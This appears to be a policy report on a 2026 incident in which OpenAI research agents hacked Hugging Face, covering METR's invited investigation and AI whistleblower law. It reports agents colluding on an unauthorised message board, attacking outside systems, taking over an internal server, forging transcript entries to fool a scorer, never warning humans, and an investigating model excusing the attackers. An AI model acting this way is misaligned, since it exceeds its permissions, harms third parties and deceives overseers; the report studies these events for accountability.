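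Disclosure by the victim worked rather better. Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI a known incident to compare its findings with, and OpenAI's search after the attack found cases that nobody had reported. Axios noted that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. But a public announcement has limited effect on a company that does not suspect itself. On 16 July Hugging Face described a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on a tool for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt a server that its own security-testing agents had taken over, yet it still wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. If it had checked its logs that day, it might have identified its agents on 17 July instead of 20 July, by which time the attack had already been over for four days.

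## METR's investigation inside OpenAI

Nearly everything the public knows about OpenAI's side of the July attack comes from OpenAI. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by three outside researchers whom the company let into its offices. It describes their findings and the conditions under which they worked. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, took part as a METR contractor. No law required OpenAI to admit them, so their work shows what independent evaluation can achieve when it depends on the developer's consent.

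### Six days instead of two

The researchers arrived on the evening of 29 July, nine days after OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. They expected to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no fee, in keeping with METR's policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

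The investigators relied mainly on the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Their conclusions changed as the set of transcripts grew during the investigation.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Nothing with confidence; the full message board reached them late on the last day |
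| 5–6 August | The same 285 | More about the agents' reasoning, and that the transcripts left out most of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who had written and read which messages, and how the agents' large projects developed |

The researchers found the gap by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and gathered more transcripts. With the final set, the researchers could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them.

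The missing data had hidden some important facts until the third visit. The researchers then learned that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would probably have contained neither finding.

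OpenAI deserves some credit for this. On 3 August, the researchers offered to go ahead with the evidence they had, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted because assembling everything would have taken much longer. But after its own check confirmed how much was missing, it supplied most of the missing data. Still, nothing obliged OpenAI to send the third invitation, and a company with more to hide might not have sent it.

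### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. In practice the researchers studied a single week, because only one of their transcripts dated from before 7 July.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six closely matched questions that METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, but it also suited OpenAI because outside experts had built the test. The answer only partly favoured OpenAI. Impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them the means to run for days.

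The agreement excluded several larger questions:

- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether it was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked.

The agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. Checking OpenAI's report was out of scope too, and the researchers did not see that report before both reports came out on 26 August.

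OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' text, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to quoting thirty snippets of the agents' raw chain of thought, citing intellectual property. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, so the public version paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. They received the last redactions two days before publication.

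The researchers had one useful safeguard, which was that they could state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acknowledgement in the text. They wrote that it had not. This lets readers who cannot see the cuts learn whether they mattered from someone who did see them. One of the acknowledged cuts concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model that did most of the damage, which outsiders would very much like to know.

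### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. The researchers searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

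Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, for instance by faking the result of a command. The researchers found only small, obvious trials, but acknowledge that they might have missed more skilful forgeries.

Wijk and colleagues report that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have had full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. The clearest attempts to mislead people were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets of the hacking. Some accounts made the tampering sound more sinister than it was, including Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, which told readers that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's staff.

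These findings added a good deal to OpenAI's account. OpenAI's report did not include a count of the attacking agents, but the company accepted METR's figure as accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI and METR partly agree on motive. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver of the attack, but it accepts that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, because of what they believed about the scorer.

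OpenAI found that no tampering it observed had changed the logs its monitors use, whereas the outside researchers found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. These findings can both be true if the agents never altered an existing entry but caused false ones to be recorded. That could still mislead a monitor that treats each new entry as accurate, although the steps an agent took to set up the forgery would remain visible.

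The report also shows that most of the attack had stopped before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The researchers suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet, so most of it seems to have stopped by luck.

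### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that made up about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, points out the paradox that people may need AI to investigate AI. The model's safety filters hindered the work, much as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off for the researchers.

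The model was a poor assistant in some respects. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. It once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another time it made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught these errors late and expect that others remain.

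The model also tended to side with the attackers. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked for a second review, and another copy of the model replied that the first may have overstated the problem, because the attacker had the approval of the other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of the model lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed one.

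This is a plausible source of common-cause failure, because whatever led Sol to help the attackers could also lead it to excuse them. A model from another company would have been a safer reader, or at least a useful second one. But the researchers believe a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. They searched the full set of transcripts for agents evading security checks, but even with AI they did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis.

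The remaining gaps in the data look less serious. The researchers estimate that they had data on a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, though some agents also communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to delete messages, but the researchers think it unlikely that any agent did.

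METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers write in a footnote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

They deserve credit for disclosing this, and the report contains several facts that OpenAI had good reason to dislike. The pressure probably affected wording and emphasis more than findings, but readers cannot check this because they do not know which judgements it affected. An auditor who hopes to be invited back faces this pressure even if the company never makes a threat.

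### The dispute over the terms

The terms soon drew criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators were asking why the researchers had only six days, and why OpenAI had limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, excluding the agents' earlier attempts to escape. The New York Times reported on 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms, supplied data on only one week and limited other access. Six days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal relied on that report in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, asking whether OpenAI had refused any of the researchers' requests and whether it had given them complete records of the agents' instructions for the whole operation (Blumenthal, 2026).

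The charge about the single week is right in substance, though the official period was longer. The charge of restricted access needs qualifying, because the researchers describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and OpenAI gave them far more access than it had first planned. Its restrictions limited which questions the researchers could investigate much more than the evidence available on the questions it had agreed to.

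The German wiki case shows why the choice of questions mattered. Reuters reported it nine days after the METR team published. The people who found the wiki edits had no access to OpenAI, whereas the METR team was working inside the company. Several OpenAI researchers had already told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The team mentioned this in a footnote, but the agreement excluded the question of whether the July attack belonged to a broader pattern. Blumenthal also cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

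METR argues that accepting the terms was justified because a voluntary investigation at an early stage is valuable and had hardly any precedent. In a statement that Forlini quotes, it thanked OpenAI for the data and the conversations with staff, and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". This argument has some merit. If METR had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's report, would not have known the number of attackers, and would have had less reason to question the official motive.

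Later events give METR some support. Its list of publications shows that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October. An unflattering report in August had evidently not ended its access, and the second project lasted much longer than six days. But the researchers had been anxious to protect this kind of access, so the second project does not show that they would have kept it after a harsher report.

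This precedent could also set a low standard. Another company could now admit three people for two days, choose the dates, edit the result and cite OpenAI's example. Whether METR was wise to use the word "excellent" depends on whether later investigations have broader terms, and "good for a first attempt" would have been safer.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had published a plan for such investigations on 28 July, one day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would systematically record incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and choose the most serious for deeper study. Independent researchers would lead these studies or at least review them in depth.

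A full study would first establish the facts of the incident, much as the researchers did at OpenAI, and then look for the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR expects such a study to take weeks or months. It accepts that a narrower inquiry, such as the August report, could give the public basic facts sooner.

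| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly complete transcripts for the week of the attack, and one from earlier |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
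| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For the deepest studies, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

The last two rows contain most of what an investigator would need to explain the behaviour. Transcripts show what an agent was thinking when it joined the attack, but not which part of its training made it likely to think that way. Retraining could show this, at least in principle, because an investigator can remove the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour goes away. However, retraining would be expensive, and few companies would let an outsider order it.

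OpenAI reports that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced them. It believes agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. It also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

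All of this may well be right, and the part about training is unflattering to the company. But the hundredfold reduction is one of the most reassuring claims in OpenAI's account, and the METR team had no opportunity to test it under the terms of its investigation.

In response to the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and withdrew it from its own researchers. This is hard to fault as a safety measure, but it creates another obstacle by stopping anyone from rerunning the model to learn what triggers the behaviour. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, an investigator with a secure enough facility could still rerun it.

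### An investigator who needs no invitation

The usual model for something stronger is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. According to Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whose proposal Common Dreams reports, the NTSB can subpoena evidence, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body with similar powers for serious AI incidents. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

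Such a body would have set its own dates and questions. It would almost certainly have extended its review back to May, when the agents first used a message board, and forward to the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Its staff would not have had to worry about being invited back. It would still have withheld some information, since Arnold and Llerena accept that the law should protect certain secrets, but the company would no longer have made the final decision on what to remove.

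A duty to preserve evidence might also have helped. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there. This was five days before the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody would have called in an accident investigator yet. The duty would have saved the messages only if the law had treated the takeover of an internal server as an accident in itself.

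AI incidents can also be harder to notice than air crashes. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face and Medicare. A subpoena is of little use to an agency that does not know there is anything to investigate. Statutory investigation would therefore work much better alongside a disclosure rule, which would need to cover incidents that did no visible harm.

Investigating with the company's consent has some practical advantages. The METR team was inside OpenAI within nine days of the company's discovery and published 37 days after it, which a new federal agency might struggle to match. Staff may also talk more freely to researchers their employer has invited than to officials whose findings could reach a prosecutor. An agency would have faced the same mass of transcripts and would probably have needed AI models to read them, though it could have taken longer. Arnold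 and Llerena want their proposed body to work with groups such as METR. This seems sensible, because invited researchers could establish the first facts quickly and the agency could then pursue whatever the company had ruled out of scope.

Without such an agency, politicians have had to question OpenAI by letter. Blumenthal asked for a reply by 24 September. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due on 1 October, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senators can draw attention to a company, but few of their offices could analyse 1,300 transcripts.

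Any investigator also needs evidence that people can read. The METR team's conclusions about motive depend heavily on the agents' chain of thought. Blumenthal notes that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, as "less monitorable". He adds that safety researchers, some of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in the model could make similar investigations harder. Subpoenaing a company's records would not recover reasoning that a model never wrote down.

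## Employee warnings at OpenAI, from the 2024 exit agreements to the 2026 dismissals

Investigators have to ask people when written records are not enough. METR's team questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the July attack. How much a researcher can tell an outsider depends partly on what they have promised their employer, and such promises had already caused a public row in 2024.

### The exit agreements

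In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

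This agreement went well beyond the protection of trade secrets that companies often ask for. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it covered criticism based on facts already public. A former employee could have lost a large sum of money for repeating a published complaint.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign his exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press covered the story, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would leave them out of future contracts. It has also said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat of losing equity worked best on people who signed and kept quiet, and OpenAI had no reason to cancel theirs.

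OpenAI's retreat also did not guarantee that critics could sell their shares. The shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depended on occasional company-approved sales, called tender offers, to turn them into cash. In the summer of 2024, senators asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude its critics from these sales. The company answered by repeating its promise about vested equity, so a critic might keep the shares but never be able to sell them.

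LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the law behind the dispute did not change either. American law usually lets adults give up their rights by contract. A judge might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but few people would risk their savings on that. Kokotajlo's refusal succeeded because journalists took an interest, and the next person to refuse might not get the same attention.

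### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned.
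- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

By then, OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle. The fourth is the hardest for any company to accept, because the employee who wants to publish would normally also be the one who decides that the other routes have failed.

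Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. This was fair, since readers had little to go on except the signatories' jobs and reputations. But the signatories were complaining about confidentiality agreements, and it is much safer for someone who has signed one to say that they are worried than to say why. The second request would partly solve this problem, because an official or an independent expert could look at the details without publishing them.

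### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers only reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is a useful example because it is strong in other respects and most companies that develop frontier models are headquartered there. It forbids employers from punishing a worker who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The worker needs reasonable grounds for the report but does not have to be right. The law also forbids employers from adopting policies that stop staff from making such reports.

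LawAI describes a case in which a company's own tests show that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests warns the government in confidence. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release broke some law or regulation. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case involving cyberattacks, and add that a prosecutor might find an offence to charge after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But the employee has to decide whether to warn the government before the disaster, relying on a legal theory that no court has tested.

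The events of 2026 illustrate the gap. An employee who told a federal agency about the agents' message board on 27 June would have struggled to name a law that OpenAI had broken. By 13 July, naming one would have been much easier, but the agents' activity involving Hugging Face had already ended.

Some states offer stronger protection. Illinois protects workers who report, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and New York also covers dangers that involve no violation of law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has filled part of the gap in California, though Sayidali and colleagues object that it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

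### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before October 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed in 2024, said the company had objected to his sharing a safety document with outside researchers, although he had first removed what he thought was sensitive. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In both cases OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety warnings, and outsiders could not check it.

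The next case was closer to independent evaluation. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety:

- Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. He was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.
- Mikita Balesni also worked on monitoring and on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.
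- Jasmine Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each added a statement on social media. OpenAI replied the next day. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides, as does Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays coverage from TechCrunch and CNBC.

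| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They mishandled sensitive information, in a "pattern of misconduct" and a "significant breach of trust" | Korbak: OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. Wang: it told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. Balesni: it told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations |
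| Were the rules clear? | Yes, and an investigation found that the three had broken them | No. OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and the three followed the norms of the time |
| Was METR the issue? | OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face | Korbak says it was, but that OpenAI told him so only in conversation |
| Was it retaliation? | No. An internal memo states that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests |

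It is undisputed that OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening the email. All three had posted publicly in September about safety concerns or the need for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI has not named the policies it believes they broke or described the information.

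OpenAI's position on METR is less clear than it appears in the table. Forlini reports that the company drew no connection with METR, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it. The researchers also deny being the source of an article in The Information about a less monitorable design in OpenAI's newest models. They write that the article harmed their work, and that OpenAI never asked them about a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board.

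It is hard to say who is right. The researchers' account is far more detailed, but they chose the details and have not seen whatever OpenAI's investigators collected. OpenAI's account contains almost nothing that anyone could check. An employer has decent reasons not to publish evidence about named people, and describing the leaked information might leak it again. But those reasons hardly apply to Wang's case. OpenAI could confirm or deny, without revealing any secret, that she asked for her access to be removed and that she reported the email within minutes.

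The three accusations may also not be equally justified. One employee could have opened an email by accident while another really did send a document to the wrong person. Because OpenAI described the cases as one pattern, outsiders cannot accept one accusation and doubt another.

### Would existing law have helped them?

Korbak summed up his defence as "Talking to METR was my job." Lawyers call warnings that employees give as part of their normal work "duty speech". Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that protection for duty speech varies between states, so an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was just doing their job and so was not a whistleblower. This loophole is serious in AI because finding and reporting danger is the whole job of the people most likely to see it.

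California's section 1102.5 closes that loophole because it applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. But it would probably not help Korbak. METR is a private organisation, so talking to it is neither a report to a government agency nor a report inside the company. He was also helping with an investigation his employer had approved, which is quite different from accusing his employer of a crime.

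The September posts have the same problem. Another California law, SB 497, treats a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The three lost their jobs within weeks of posting, but a public post about the pace of AI development does not report lawbreaking to anyone the section lists. Balesni did speak to suitable people, the board members, but those conversations would count only if he had been reporting a violation of the law. By his account, he was discussing an agreement between companies.

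A lawsuit could still help, because a court can order an employer to produce its evidence. Without a lawsuit, the public depends on what each side chooses to release. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either account.

### Why evaluators need staff who can talk

The dismissals could make staff more guarded with evaluators, whichever side is right. Even if OpenAI is right that all three broke clear rules, METR lost its technical contact, and every remaining employee learned that mishandling information while working with outsiders can end a career. If the researchers are right, employees learned something worse, that they could be fired in October for conduct their managers had accepted in August.

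A footnote in METR's August report includes a remark by OpenAI researchers about earlier message boards, which more guarded staff might have held back. Whether the researchers breached confidentiality by making it depends on which subjects OpenAI's rules let staff discuss. The remark was helpful if the rules allow any question about the models' behaviour, but it could be misconduct if they allow only the seven agreed questions.

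The company writes those rules, applies them and decides on the punishment. It can therefore sign a generous agreement and still narrow an outside investigation by making staff nervous about going beyond the minimum. It might do this unintentionally, because employees who can't tell where the limit is will usually stop well short of it.

Some invented numbers, of the kind used earlier, suggest how much this could matter. Suppose that employee reports catch 30 per cent of serious problems, and that evaluators catch 60 per cent if staff talk to them freely but only 40 per cent if they don't. If the two checks are independent, open staff give this result:

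1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72, or 72 per cent caught

Now suppose that a controversial dismissal frightens people. Employee reports fall by half, to 15 per cent, and the evaluators fall back to 40:

1 − (0.85 × 0.6) = 0.49, or 49 per cent caught

If fear had reduced only the employees' reports, the two checks would still have caught 66 per cent. Most of the damage therefore comes from fear's effect on the evaluators, who do not work for OpenAI and have not been threatened. Fear among staff is a common-cause failure because it weakens two checks that seem separate.

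The dismissals were also badly timed for OpenAI. On 12 September Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Korbak and colleagues describe this as a public commitment and fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon it or to cut back its work with METR. Altman's phrase alone is not quite a promise, but Koch notes that about two weeks later, two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

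OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include embedding outside auditors in the company, keeping models monitorable and supporting open discussion with outside safety groups. METR's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October, is a good sign, but it may have depended a good deal on staff conversations from before the dismissals, and it provides little evidence of how freely people talk now. "Employee-like access" to computer systems would also be less useful if employees were afraid to explain what was in them.

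### How frightened are the staff?

Korbak and co-authors, who no longer worked at OpenAI when they wrote, say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in making this claim, although they probably still had plenty of friends at the company.

There are some further clues about how willing OpenAI's staff are to speak up. All four of the "Right to Warn" signatories who still worked at OpenAI in 2024 signed anonymously. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing the development of AI, though asking for an industry-wide policy is much safer than reporting a failure in one's own team. The METR researchers found OpenAI's staff forthcoming in August. These clues come from different groups in different situations, and none measures how many people would report a serious danger to a manager or a regulator. An anonymous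 survey by someone outside the company, repeated after events like those of October, would be far better evidence.

Employees also stay silent because they believe nothing will happen if they report, which Ganz and Koch consider the main deterrent. Even an OpenAI engineer protected against retaliation might reasonably wonder what an ordinary state attorney general's office would do with a warning about agents leaving notes on a server. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies acknowledge a report by a set deadline, tell the whistleblower what they have done and employ people who understand AI.

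### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a companion bill in the House.

It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

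- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let foreign countries or criminals steal a model or the methods behind it.

They could report to a manager with the power to investigate, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or a member of Congress. A reasonable belief would be enough. The second item is the most important change because it covers dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

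An employee would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, which is far easier than proving it was the sole reason. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like that of the executive dismissed in January, so this provision would make a real difference. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, but no more than ten years in total.

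The bill also states that no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report, and it could not force a dispute into private arbitration, out of public view.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and say where they want it to go further. Their analysis comes from AIWI, a non-profit that helps AI whistleblowers. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, worked on several of the articles cited here. The group knows the subject well, but it advocates broad protection.

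| Topic | What the bill provides | What its supporters want to add |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including outside evaluators |
| Lawbreaking | Violations of federal law | Violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53 |
| Lawful dangers | A company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger | Protection for reporting the danger itself, whatever the response |
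| Recipients | Managers, government agencies and Congress | The public, if other routes fail or the danger is serious and imminent |
| Pay | Double back pay | Explicit cover for shares and similar rewards |
| Immigration | No explicit protection | A ban on retaliation through a worker's visa |
| Penalties | None, apart from what the company owes the whistleblower | Fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and criminal penalties for individuals |

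The gap for evaluators comes from their working arrangements. METR's researchers had an agreement with OpenAI but took no fee, and they are neither its employees nor its contractors. If one of them found that a developer had reported only its best test results, the bill, as Gitau and colleagues read it, would give that person no protection against the developer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, had a similar problem. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the protection to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' staff.

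Protecting evaluators from retaliation would also have limits. A developer can punish an outside evaluator by not inviting it back, and METR's researchers have admitted that they worry about this. Gitau and colleagues want the ban on retaliation to apply to any organisation that can influence an evaluator's work under a contract. But if the contract has ended, someone would have to prove that the report was the reason the developer did not invite the evaluator back, and a developer rarely needs a reason not to start a new voluntary project.

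The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, but the bill does not define an appropriate response. If an employee had gone to the government on 7 July to say that OpenAI's hacking tests should not restart, the company could have pointed to its repairs of the previous two days. Agents attacked Hugging Face four days later. Gitau and colleagues propose removing the phrase, which would let the employee win without having to prove that the repairs were inadequate.

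Whether back pay includes equity matters because AI companies pay their staff so heavily in it. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If back pay covered only the cash part, doubling it would produce roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work. That is close to the engineer's normal pay, so the "double" remedy would do little more than replace the loss. Under existing case law, courts would probably count at least some equity, but an engineer deciding whether to speak up would prefer to know in advance.

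A single award of that size would not trouble a large developer. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue would be more likely to worry its lawyers, since a company with $5 billion in revenue would owe $50 million. The supporters' proposals on criminal penalties are more doubtful. Managers who fear prison might avoid dismissing even an employee who really had leaked secrets, which would bring the public little benefit.

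The bill would have let Kokotajlo take a serious danger to Congress whatever he had signed, but he wanted to criticise the company openly. The bill does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, so an agreement not to criticise the company in public could have remained in force. Korbak was talking to a private evaluator, which is not on the bill's list of recipients. The amendment on evaluators would not have helped him either, because it protects evaluators who report on a developer and does not cover a developer's employees who talk to evaluators. The executive dismissed in January would have had the best chance of protection, if she could show that her objections concerned a substantial and specific danger.

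As of August 2026, the bill had not come to a vote. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had put nearly identical language into an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower provisions.

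### The case for keeping secrets

OpenAI's strongest argument is that a company training frontier models has secrets that could do real damage in the wrong hands, which is true whether or not it treated these three people fairly. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure by an employee would let a company obtain a rival's model or training methods by hiring someone who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public warning about a dangerous ability could also help a hostile government or a criminal reproduce it.

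Teams also need to trust one another. Colleagues who expect every draft to reach an outside organisation may stop writing down their doubts, leaving evaluators with a tidier but less useful record. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI made a version of this argument in its public statement, saying that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". Korbak and colleagues also want a high-trust culture, but one that includes the outside organisations.

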